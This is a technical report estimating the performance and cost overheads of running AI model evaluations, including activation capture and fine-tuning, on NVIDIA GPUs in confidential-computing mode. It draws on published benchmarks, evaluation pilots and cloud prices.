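How much this matters depends on how often data crosses the network. A model might have 100 layers and represent each token as 16,384 two-byte numbers, or 32 KB. With a pipeline split, the first server runs the first 50 layers and sends its results to the second, so each pass needs one large transfer. With a tensor split across both servers, each layer needs two all-reduces, so each pass sends 200 all-reduces over the network.

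The table estimates the copying time that the detour adds, using the B200's copy time of 30 microseconds plus 0.1 nanoseconds per byte. Each crossing is counted as one copy out of a GPU and one into a GPU. The decode step serves 32 requests, and the prefill pass processes 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens each.

| Split and number of GPU links used | Decode step | Prefill pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one link | 0.3 ms | 0.2 s |
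| Pipeline, eight links | 0.1 ms | 0.03 s |
| Tensor, one link | 54 ms | 43 s |
| Tensor, eight links | 17 ms | 5.4 s |

These are lower limits because they leave out the network and its encryption, and assume that the software reaches the speed of a plain copy test. In the eight-link rows, each GPU sends an eighth of the data through its own encrypted link, and the receiving GPUs reassemble it over NVLink.

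The pipeline split looks tolerable, since 0.3 milliseconds would add only 1.5% to a 20-millisecond decode step. The prefill delay is more noticeable, but the servers can hide part of it by sending one group of prompts while they compute the next. A tensor split would nearly double the length of the same decode step, even with eight links. Operators usually avoid tensor splits between servers even on ordinary machines, because the network is slower than NVLink, and CC mode gives them a much stronger reason to do so. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model's experts over both servers has a similar problem, because each mixture-of-experts layer needs two exchanges.

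For a model that needs two servers, it therefore makes sense to use tensor or expert parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between them. An evaluator with thousands of prompts can easily supply the several batches needed to keep both servers busy.

Some operators also use separate servers for prefill and decode, so that long prompts don't delay token generation. The prefill server must then send each prompt's KV cache to the decode server. At 0.25 MB per token, the cache for a prompt of 8,192 tokens is 2 GB. Copying it out of one GPU and into another would take about 0.4 seconds at 10 GB/s, or 0.05 seconds if eight GPUs each sent an eighth. This happens once per prompt, so it mainly delays the first token. However, cache arriving over the network could compete with the small copies in each decode step, as cache restored from CPU memory did on a B300.

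Asad and Grunseid call this arrangement a harder integration problem in CC mode and did not measure it. Yin and Wang left network transfers and GPUDirect for future work, and Verma and Drean took measurements only within one server. Evaluators generally don't need separate prefill servers, which mostly help services that promise quick responses. If the model fits on one server, they can use a second server to run another copy.

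### A fallback at 10 MB/s

Yin and Wang saw 10 MB/s when NCCL had to work without NVLink, which shows how badly untuned software can perform. At that rate, the single pipeline crossing in the example would take 0.1 seconds per decode step and nearly two minutes per prefill pass. The 200 crossings of a tensor split would take over 20 seconds per token.

Encryption cannot explain such a low rate, because a confidential B300 exchanged data with its CPU about a thousand times as fast. Yin and Wang give no figure with CC mode off, so it is unknown how much of the slowdown confidential computing caused. The rate was also measured over a fallback path inside one server, not over a real network. The result is mainly a warning that a program can keep running over a very slow path. Before booking two servers for a long test, an evaluator should measure the transfer rate between them in CC mode.

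### The training study with a 41-fold slowdown

The worst published slowdowns come from training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs was 41.6 times slower in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of sealed environment that CC mode creates. The average slowdown across six models was 8.68 times. The paper also reports an 81.8-fold slowdown for GPT-2-XL on eight GPUs.

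In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs then average their gradients, the numbers that say how to adjust each parameter. PyTorch, the software used here, starts exchanging gradients in blocks while the GPUs are still computing, which normally hides the communication. If *n* GPUs make *k* such exchanges around a ring, the four-step count by Lee and colleagues gives

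4*k*(*n* − 1)

encryption and decryption operations, each with an authentication check. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per training step, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs.

These slowdowns were measured in emulation, because NVIDIA had not released a driver for encrypted multi-GPU training. Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU functions to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the data, then checked this method against a real H100 in CC mode, paired with an Intel Xeon Gold 6548Y+ processor. Emulated and real training times differed by 1.3% on average for the language models and by up to 16% for the two image models. But the check used a single GPU, so it covered only transfers between CPU and GPU. They had no real system on which to check encrypted transfers between GPUs, which account for nearly all of the 41-fold slowdown.

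Their own tuning suggests that the emulated encryption was slow mostly because of a fixed delay per exchange, which real hardware may not have. When they increased the size of each exchange from 44 to 430 MB, almost ten times as much data, its encryption took only 1.6 times as long. This change cut the number of exchanges from 145 to 9 and the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 to 3.03 times. After tuning, the slowdown on two GPUs was 1.62 times.

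The measured slowdown from Blackwell's hardware encryption is far smaller, at about 1 millisecond per gigabyte on B200s. Each GPT-2-XL training step exchanges up to 6 GB of gradients, so encryption would add about 6 milliseconds to a step that took at least 200 milliseconds, an increase of at most 3%. Asad and Grunseid also measured training on eight B200s, with the models split differently, and found that steps took 1.11 to 1.24 times as long.

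The 41-fold figure is therefore weak evidence about current GPUs in one server, and it doesn't measure network performance. Lee and colleagues, however, expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck once training spreads over several servers. Their tuning result should apply there too, because the detour through the CPU also adds a fixed delay to each copy. Software that sends a few large messages will slow down much less than software that sends many small ones.

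### How trusted I/O works

Trusted I/O would remove the bounce buffer by letting an approved device read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory. It combines two standards for PCIe devices. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls which devices the virtual machine trusts. The process has four steps:

1. A trusted component on the host, separate from the operator's software, authenticates the device and sets up keys for the link. Hardware at both ends then encrypts everything that crosses it.
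2. The host assigns the device to the confidential virtual machine, and the device locks its configuration. If the host later changes a locked setting, the device leaves its trusted state.
3. The virtual machine checks the device's certificates, firmware measurements and a report of its interface, and accepts or rejects it.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the CPU lets the device use DMA on private memory.

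A GPU could then fetch a prompt or a block of weights directly from private memory, much as it does with CC mode off. The link hardware would do the encryption that CPU cores do now. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both the CPU and the GPU must support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

The table compares this design with the overheads of CC mode. The entries are inferences from how the parts work, because nobody has published a test of a GPU with trusted I/O.

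| Cost of CC mode | Would trusted I/O remove it? |
|---|---|
| CPU encryption and bounce-buffer copies | Yes |
| Copies that block the program | Probably |
| Slower kernel launches | Perhaps in part |
| Network detour | Only if the network card supports it too |
| NVLink encryption | No |
| Lost multicast | No |
| Disabled timers and performance counters | No |

With direct access, the GPU could again copy data in the background, and serving software could read back tokens without a special worker thread. It is less certain that direct access would speed up launches, because Verma and Drean found that most of the launch delay came before the encryption.

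Asad and Grunseid point out that the network card and the GPU would both have to join the trusted area. GPUDirect RDMA could then work again, but the servers would still have to encrypt the data they send each other, preferably on the network card.

Multicast would stay disabled because it depends on the NVSwitch chips, which have nothing to do with PCIe.

An evaluator with a patched engine on one server would gain little from trusted I/O. Patched engines lose only 2 to 8% on long answers, and some of that loss may come from NVLink. Trusted I/O would cut the time to load a terabyte of weights through eight GPUs from 13 seconds to about 2, which hardly matters in a test that runs for hours. The gain should be much larger for unpatched software, for models that keep part of their data in CPU memory, and above all for models that need several servers.

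### What was available in late 2026

Blackwell GPUs have the hardware for trusted I/O, but the software that NVIDIA documented in 2025 did not use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access in one place as an option with compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers, and in another as a future feature. In NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the B200 mode is "Single GPU Passthrough with a Bounce Buffer". In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

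Linux also needs support for the CPU makers' versions, which are Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO. Developers from several chip architectures are building a common framework for them. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases of work:

- encrypting the PCIe link, which involves only the host;
- locking a device and letting the virtual machine accept it;
- opening private memory to the device's DMA;
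- adding certificates and measurements for device attestation.

Speed improves only in the third phase, because the bounce buffer is needed until the device can access private memory. A machine advertised as having PCIe link encryption may therefore be no faster.

In February 2026, Kardashevskiy submitted patches for the second phase on AMD processors. Intel's work was at an earlier stage. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in March and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target that Xu called "quite aggressive". The third phase requires changes to KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and the series made none. Support could reach customers before it reaches standard Linux, because hardware vendors also ship their own modified kernels. Yin and Wang used one from Intel. There is no public confirmation that a cloud provider offered direct access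 between a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in late 2026.

Network encryption is further along. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's claim that its DOCA software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s. CPUs would then no longer have to encrypt traffic between servers, but this would not by itself let a network card read a confidential GPU's memory, so the data could still have to pass through both bounce buffers.

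Vendors' use of the term "TEE-I/O" can mislead buyers. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises Blackwell GPUs as the first with TEE-I/O, then describes encrypted traffic over NVLink, which already works without trusted I/O. Buyers should ask whether the GPU and the network card can each access private memory directly.

NVIDIA has also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which runs without a virtual machine on a server dedicated to one customer. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026) reports that the company announced it on 21 October 2026 for frontier developers that use other firms' data centers. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the model owner operates and verifies the environment, and the infrastructure provider stays outside it. This suits an owner who distrusts the cloud company. In an outside evaluation, though, the owner would run the machine that receives the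 secret test prompts, so the evaluator would need proof that the owner's staff cannot read them. NVIDIA gives no speed comparison with a confidential virtual machine.

### Racks of 72 GPUs

Connecting a larger group of GPUs by NVLink avoids the network. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs this way. The Blackwell versions, GB200 and GB300, pair them with 36 NVIDIA Grace CPUs, and the newer Vera Rubin version uses 36 Vera CPUs.

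Evidence conflicts on whether Blackwell racks can protect a model across the whole rack, but most of it indicates that they cannot. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA finished the Grace design before Arm had finalized its confidential computing standard, so the CPU does not support it. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for confidential containers includes eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers but no GB200 or GB300 rack. Nertney and Mandakolathur name only Intel and AMD processors as suitable hosts and give a limit of eight GPUs per virtual machine.

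However, Supermicro advertises confidential computing for both its B300 servers and its GB300 racks. In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the missing support on a small desktop machine applied to all Grace-Blackwell chips. The reply was that only the desktop chip lacked support, which implies that the GB200 has some. Both claims could be true of the GPUs alone, since Blackwell GPUs have the protective hardware whichever CPU they are attached to. Neither describes a confidential virtual machine on Grace or a model protected across 72 GPUs.

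NVIDIA's marketing strongly suggests that its Blackwell racks do not extend confidential computing to the whole system. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative named Harris says the Vera CPU's confidential-computing feature makes Vera Rubin the first rack-scale trusted environment. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* also calls it the first rack to offer the protection across the entire system. NVIDIA would have little reason to call this a first if its Blackwell racks had already achieved it. An evaluator offered a confidential GB200 or GB300 rack should ask for attestation reports for its CPUs as well as its GPUs.

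A Vera Rubin rack would hold any model that anyone is likely to evaluate soon. Its 72 GPUs have 288 GB of memory each, or about 20.7 TB in total. Setting aside a fifth of that leaves room for about 8 trillion parameters at 16 bits or 17 trillion at 8 bits. Each CPU adds 1.5 TB of memory and connects to its GPUs over a form of NVLink at up to 1.8 TB per second, according to CRN Asia. If that link can carry protected data at full speed, loading weights and moving KV cache would be far faster than over the encrypted PCIe link of a B300 server.

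Tech Edition reported in June 2026 that Vera Rubin had entered production, and listed Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud and Lambda among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. The list does not show which of these providers rent out whole racks with the protection turned on.

NVIDIA claims near-native performance across the rack in confidential mode, but the benchmark it cites ran on B300s in an eight-GPU server. The rack could outperform that server because its CPUs and GPUs have a faster connection. However, an exchange among 72 GPUs involves more transfers than one among eight, and slow launches or lost multicast would delay each exchange, so the rack could also perform worse. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the rack's switches can add partial sums in confidential mode. Testing one large model on 8, 16 and 72 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off, would show whether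 the performance loss grows with the number of GPUs.

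## Costs specific to evaluation: benchmark runs, model internals and fine-tuning

CC mode slows an evaluator who only sends prompts and reads answers about as much as it slows a commercial service. The slowdown is larger for an evaluator who looks inside the model or trains it. In published tests, CC mode made recording a model's internal activity take about a third longer and cut fine-tuning throughput by 10 to 32%.

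### Benchmark runs and agent runs

A benchmark run has all its questions at the start and nobody is waiting for any particular answer, so the evaluator can keep as many requests in progress as the KV cache allows. A commercial service has less freedom because it cannot choose when requests arrive and its users expect quick answers. Agent evaluations usually have only one request in progress per task, because the model works over many turns, calling tools such as a code interpreter and reading their output.

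The tests closest to these workloads are Asad and Grunseid's runs of MiniMax-M2.7 on patched SGLang and Verma and Drean's runs of Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM, both on eight GPUs:

| Type of evaluation | Closest test | Throughput loss, patched | Throughput loss, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with short answers | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% | Not measured |
| Benchmark with long answers | 128 requests | 5.4% | 32% |
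| A single agent | 1 request | None | 54% |

CC mode therefore slows benchmarks with long answers less than those with short ones. A single agent has the smallest slowdown when the engine is patched, but the largest when it is unmodified.

The throughput loss could exceed 14.4% with short answers, and many multiple-choice tests need only one letter. In the MiniMax tests, 32 requests with 256-token answers took 4.8 seconds with CC mode off and 5.6 with it on. Another 256 tokens per answer added 2.3 seconds in both modes. Subtracting that time leaves about 2.5 and 3.3 seconds for reading the prompts and starting the requests, so a one-letter test would lose about a quarter of its throughput. Such tests are quick, though, and at 25 milliseconds per question, CC mode would add about four minutes to a test with 10,000 questions. If the delay comes with each prefill pass, as the MiniMax results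 suggest, letting the engine read more prompts per pass would shorten the total delay.

Models that fit on one GPU lose less performance on short answers. When Asad and Grunseid ran Nemotron-3-Super-120B on a B200, CC mode increased the average time to first token by 2 to 10%. Hazy Research measured an overhead of just under 1% on an H100, also on a workload that is mostly prefill. Reasoning models avoid the short-answer slowdown for a different reason: they may write thousands of tokens before giving a one-letter answer.

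At the end of a large batch, only the few requests with the longest answers are still running. Confidential computing slows an unmodified engine by the largest percentage during this phase. Starting with the questions likely to need the longest answers shortens it.

An evaluator with hundreds of agent tasks can run many of them in parallel, so the load resembles an ordinary batch. However, every tool call starts a new request. If each new request adds 25 milliseconds of delay, as with MiniMax, an agent that makes 200 tool calls loses only five seconds. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, replays recorded coding sessions in its agent test. In these sessions, the context grows with every turn, and the server takes most of each request from its cache instead of recomputing it.

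An agent would lose more time if its KV cache left GPU memory. While the agent waits for a tool, the server may move the cache to CPU memory to make room for other requests, and restoring a cache in CC mode more than doubled the time to first token in Yin and Wang's B300 test. Evaluators can avoid this by running few enough agents in parallel that all their caches fit in GPU memory. CPU memory encryption may also slow the tools, but the GPU studies did not time any.

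### Two pilots with outside evaluators

Two pilots have used confidential GPUs to test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but neither measured how much CC mode slowed the work.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first evaluation, which the nonprofit OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's private questions. The evaluation ran on an H100 paired with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

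The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the model and data into the machine, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, or 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the evaluation.

Encryption can explain very little of the 71 seconds. Even the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up about 6 GB at 32 bits per parameter, and an H100 in CC mode can copy that in about a second. Trask and colleagues blame immature software for the delay.

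*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's pilot on 27 August. Two organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, they could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, covering hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore.

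The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware as a Google cloud machine with Intel TDX and one 80 GB H100, but doesn't give the run time, number of prompts or throughput. It puts the computing overhead below 5%, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. The figure of under 5% for the 2024 pilot was also taken from another source rather than measured. Wang and colleagues measured confidential H100s in Google's cloud and found losses of 11 to 18% with two open-weight models. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's own serving software, so its losses could be higher or lower.

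GPU memory limits model size, though the technical report sets no limit of its own. With a fifth of the memory reserved for the KV cache and working data, one 80 GB GPU holds about 32 billion parameters at 16 bits or 64 billion at 8 bits. For larger models, the technical report proposes clusters of many H100 or B200 servers with encrypted connections. A single server with eight B300s, which could hold about 1.8 trillion parameters at 8 bits, would be an easier next step because it avoids the slow network path.

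The operator also shuts down the sealed environment at the end of the procedure, so each new evaluation has to load the weights again, which can take over an hour with a slow loader. Running several benchmarks in one session avoids reloading the weights for each one.

The report on the Gemini pilot identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. Code review can also affect computing speed. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an owner hide parts of the inference code if the hidden parts call only approved functions from open-source libraries. Gemini depends on proprietary functions, which the team found too difficult to replace, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all the code. A version built only from open-source functions would be easier to check, but developers often write their own functions for speed, so it might run more slowly, adding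 to the slowdown from CC mode.

### Recording what happens inside the model

Some safety tests need more than the model's answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that white-box access, which lets evaluators examine the model's internals, probably allows the most accurate risk assessments. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that understanding a model's internals helps uncover hidden risks. A common way to examine the internals is to record activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

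Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight confidential H200s. It captured activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute that copies them out while vLLM runs the model. Tinfoil, which provided the confidential computing platform, published the results in a post, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). CC mode made ordinary inference take 6.7% longer and inference with activation capture 33.4% longer.

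The 6.7% is useful in its own right because it is a paired result for a very large model on Hopper, using standard vLLM. It corresponds to a throughput loss of about 6%, far below the 32 to 57% that Kimi K2.6 lost under vLLM on eight B300s. Hopper's smaller launch delay and slower computation should both reduce the loss, but the size of the gap is surprising. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't give the number of requests or the length of the texts, so part of the gap may come from an easier workload.

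OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), an announcement for an event in Brussels, reports 5–7% extra inference time on a frontier-scale model with 744 billion parameters. That range matches the result for ordinary inference. Evaluators who want activations should plan for inference to take at least a third longer.

The larger increase comes from how vllm-lens works. It attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy the activations as each layer runs. A CUDA graph replays only the recorded GPU work and skips the Python code, so vllm-lens has to run the model in eager mode, where CC mode delays every launch. McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two effects with results for a second model, which they don't name:

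| Setup | CC off | CC on | Extra time with CC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| vLLM in eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Eager mode slows the model far more than CC mode does. With CC mode off, switching from graphs to eager mode made the model 3.6 times slower, and turning on CC mode added a third to that. Capturing activations on a confidential machine took 4.9 times as long as ordinary inference on an unprotected one. An evaluator who compared only CC on with CC off would see a 38% increase and miss most of the slowdown.

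The hooks themselves take little time. Adding vllm-lens to eager mode made the model 1% faster with CC mode off and 3% slower with it on, and both differences could be noise.

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping only the layers with hooks in eager mode and running the rest from graphs. If the delay is spread evenly over the layers, capturing activations from a tenth of them in CC mode would take about 0.66 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for the current tool and a third longer than running without capture. Another option is to record the copying in the graph, so that the GPU saves the activations in its own memory without any Python code.

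CC mode would probably slow activation capture more on Blackwell, because it slows kernel launches more there. In Asad and Grunseid's eager-mode test of a 9-billion-parameter model, CC mode nearly doubled the time per token. A larger model does more work per launch and should slow down less, but nobody has published a test of activation capture on Blackwell.

Activations also have to be copied off the GPU, and they can be large. A model with 80 layers that represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers produces 1.3 MB of activations per token. Saving all of them for a prompt of 8,192 tokens means copying 10.7 GB, which takes about 1.1 seconds at 10 GB/s in CC mode and 0.2 seconds at the normal rate. Evaluators can avoid most of this by saving only the layers and tokens they need. They can also run a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in the activations, on the GPU and copy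 out only its scores.

Pour Demain's proposed design would also let evaluators change activations during a run, see which experts a model uses, and compute how small changes to the input affect the output. Changing activations with hooks would also require eager mode, so its cost should be similar to that of capture. Computing the effect of input changes requires a backward pass through the model, which is closer to training. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar design that adds a controlled exit to limit what information can leave the sealed environment. According to the paper, the confidential hardware is ready for production, but the layer that gives evaluators access to internals still needs to be built and tested. The cost of filtering every result at the exit is therefore unknown.

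### Fine-tuning the model

Evaluators sometimes need to train a model further to test it, for example to see what it can do once it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights. LoRA needs less memory and compute because it freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Verma and Drean measured both methods on eight GPUs. They ran each test once with CC mode on and once with it off:

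| Model | GPUs | Method | Throughput loss | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | Full | 18.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | Full | 21.0% | 27% |

They explain that LoRA does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination, so the delay from CC mode takes up a larger share of the time. A rough calculation supports this. In a full training step, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass. About half of the backward pass computes how to change the weights, and LoRA skips nearly all of that half, so a LoRA step takes about two thirds as long as a full one. If CC mode adds the same time to both methods, the losses for full fine-tuning imply LoRA losses of 25% for Gemma and 28% for Llama.

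The Llama prediction is close to the measured 29.7%. Gemma's measured loss is well above its prediction, so CC mode seems to have added more time to LoRA than to full fine-tuning. This may be because LoRA's added weights need many small matrix multiplications, each with its own launch. Differences in batch size between the two training recipes could also be responsible.

LoRA can still be the faster method on a confidential machine. On the same assumptions, a LoRA step for Gemma would take about 80% as long as a full fine-tuning step in CC mode, and 67% as long without it. Larger batches should narrow the gap.

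For the largest models, LoRA may also be the only practical choice. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A trillion-parameter model would then need 16 TB, or at least seven servers with eight B300s each, exchanging data over the slow network path. With LoRA, the frozen weights need 1 TB at 8 bits and fit on one server with room to spare. Verma and Drean mention working with the company Workshop Labs to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of about this size, on confidential Hopper GPUs, but they publish no figures for it.

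Asad and Grunseid found smaller losses when they trained two of their company's own models on eight B200s:

| Model and number format | Step, CC off | Step, CC on | Extra time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense, 16-bit (bf16) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 12% |
| 41-billion-parameter dense, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 19% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 10% |

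They attribute all of the extra time to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but for the dense model in bf16, these exchanges could explain about half of it. The reported computing speed implies that each step processed about 280,000 tokens. A 41-billion-parameter model might have 50 layers and represent each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers. With four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, it would exchange about 930 GB per step. At the measured overhead of 1 millisecond per gigabyte, encryption would add 0.9 seconds per step, compared with the 1.85 seconds that CC mode added.

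The FP8 result is harder to explain this way. With CC mode off, the FP8 step was slightly longer than the bf16 step, and CC mode added 3.5 seconds in FP8, almost twice as much as in bf16. Asad and Grunseid say that FP8 shortens the step while the exchanges stay the same size, so encryption takes up a larger share. But the FP8 step was not shorter, and exchanges of the same size should have added the same time. FP8 training needs extra small operations to keep the numbers in range, and CC mode may slow these down. Asad and Grunseid's advice to use bf16 for confidential training still holds, since bf16 was faster in both modes.

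The two companies measured performance losses for full training of 10 to 12% in the best setups and 18 to 21% in the others, but these results do not necessarily conflict. Asad and Grunseid used different training software, and their dense model had steps of about 14 seconds, with plenty of computation to hide launch delays. Evaluators usually fine-tune on small datasets with short steps, so Verma and Drean's figures are the safer guide.

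### Finding slowdowns without a GPU profiler

Evaluation code often needs tuning, because hooks, probes and custom training loops are far less optimized than a serving engine. A profiler normally shows which functions take the most time and when the GPU is idle. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs in CC mode but turns off GPU tracing to keep protected data from leaking. They recommend profiling the CPU, marking time ranges in CPU code, and measuring overall throughput.

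If GPU utilisation and power draw both fall when CC mode is on, the GPU is probably waiting for the CPU, which suggests blocking copies or slow launches. If utilisation reads 100% but throughput is low, rebooting the machine is a good first step, since programs run earlier can cause this.

NVIDIA's developer mode restores the performance counters, but a model owner may refuse to release secret weights to a machine in that mode. The evaluator can instead profile and time a public model of similar design. Profiling with CC mode off gives the number of launches and copies per step, and timing the same code with CC mode on shows how much those operations slow it down. The evaluator can then fix the code before the owner's weights arrive.

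## Estimating the time and money for a confidential evaluation

An evaluator can estimate the cost of a confidential test from six numbers. The run time is

*T* = *N* / (*R* × *k*) + *S*,

and the cost is

*C* = *T* × *G* × *p*.

| Term | Meaning | Where an evaluator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Output tokens the test needs | Number of prompts × average answer length × repeats, from a small trial |
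| *R* | Output tokens per second from the whole server with CC mode off | The model's owner, or a published test with similar prompts and concurrency |
| *k* | Share of throughput kept with CC mode on | A paired test of the same engine, or published losses |
| *S* | Start-up and loading time | One timed start |
| *G* | GPUs paid for, including idle ones | The provider's rules |
| *p* | Price per GPU-hour | The provider's price for a confidential machine |

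*R* and *S* must be in the same units, so the first term has to be divided by 3,600 to get hours. If a source reports extra time *x* per step instead of lost throughput, *k* = 1/(1 + *x*).

To predict the bill, the evaluator needs only the product *R* × *k*, which they can measure directly by running the first 1% of the prompts on the confidential machine. They need separate values for *R* and *k* only to work out how much of the bill comes from CC mode.

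### A billion output tokens on eight H200s

Suppose a test needs a billion output tokens from GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* gives 572 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. Its benchmarks used SGLang on ordinary machines, with 8-bit weights, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

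The 572 counts prompt tokens as well as output tokens, so dividing a billion by 8 × 572, which gives 61 hours, is the wrong calculation for this job. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* (2026) lists a rate of about 3,900 tokens per second for the whole server with eight requests at a time. Each user received about 60 tokens per second, so the server could generate at most 480, which confirms that the listed rate includes prompt tokens.

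Only a ninth of the tokens in this workload are output, so *R* is 8 × 572 / 9, or 508 output tokens per second. At that rate, a billion output tokens take 546 hours, almost 23 days. The 61 hours would be enough for about 108,000 prompts and their answers.

The table shows both jobs. The costs use Phala's on-demand price of $3.50 per hour for a confidential H200, even for the rows with CC mode off, so that only the run time differs. The costs leave out loading, which would take about an hour with a slow loader.

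| Case | A billion tokens in total | A billion output tokens | Cost of a billion output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC off | 61 hours | 546 hours | $15,300 |
| 7% throughput loss | 65 hours | 587 hours | $16,400 |
| 38% longer steps | 84 hours | 754 hours | $21,100 |
| 46% of throughput kept | 132 hours | 1,188 hours | $33,300 |
| Activation capture, CC off | 214 hours | 1,924 hours | $53,900 |
| Activation capture, CC on | 296 hours | 2,662 hours | $74,500 |

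These rows combine rates from different tests, so they are planning figures. The 7% row has the best support, because ordinary inference took 6.7% longer in Pour Demain's test of the closely related GLM-5.1 on eight confidential H200s. The 46% figure comes from running Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM and one request at a time. It is too pessimistic for a busy Hopper server, for which Verma and Drean suggest allowing about 14%.

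The 38% row leaves out the slowdown that activation capture causes on an ordinary machine. The last two rows include it, using the times that McCann-Sayles and Verma report for their second, unnamed model. Capture on a confidential machine adds about $59,200 to the ordinary bill, but it would add $38,600 of that even with CC mode off. The ratio might be lower on a busy server, where each launch does more work.

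Few tests need activations for every prompt. If the evaluator captured them for 5% of the prompts and ran the rest normally with a 7% loss, the job would take 691 hours and cost about $19,400.

### Batch size and choice of GPU

The baseline of 50 tokens per second per user suits a chat service, but a benchmark has no users waiting for replies. The H200 server reached 852 tokens per second per GPU when it handled 32 requests at a time. At that rate, the ordinary run would take 367 hours instead of 546 and cost $10,300, a far larger change than a 7% loss.

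Newer GPUs save even more. SemiAnalysis measured up to 1,947 tokens per second per GPU on eight B200s with the same 8-bit weights. Phala charges $3.80 per hour for a confidential B200, so if an evaluator can rent eight together, the job would take about 160 hours and cost $4,900 before any loss from CC mode. A 4-bit version on four B200s would cut the cost to $2,300, but the lower precision could change the model's answers.

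Published rates can show the effect of CC mode only if they come from a paired test. Phala's confidential H200 server generated about 955 output tokens per second from GLM-5.2, with 32 requests and prompts of about 8,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' ordinary server generated about 757 from GLM-5 at the same concurrency and text lengths. CC mode did not cause this 26% difference. Phala used a newer model and a newer version of SGLang, and its figures include some cache activity.

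### Prices for ordinary and confidential GPUs

Google and Microsoft publish prices that allow a direct comparison for a machine with one H100:

| Cloud | Ordinary, per hour | Confidential, per hour | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.92 | $12.02 | 10% |
| Microsoft Azure, East US 2 region | $6.98 | $6.98 | None |

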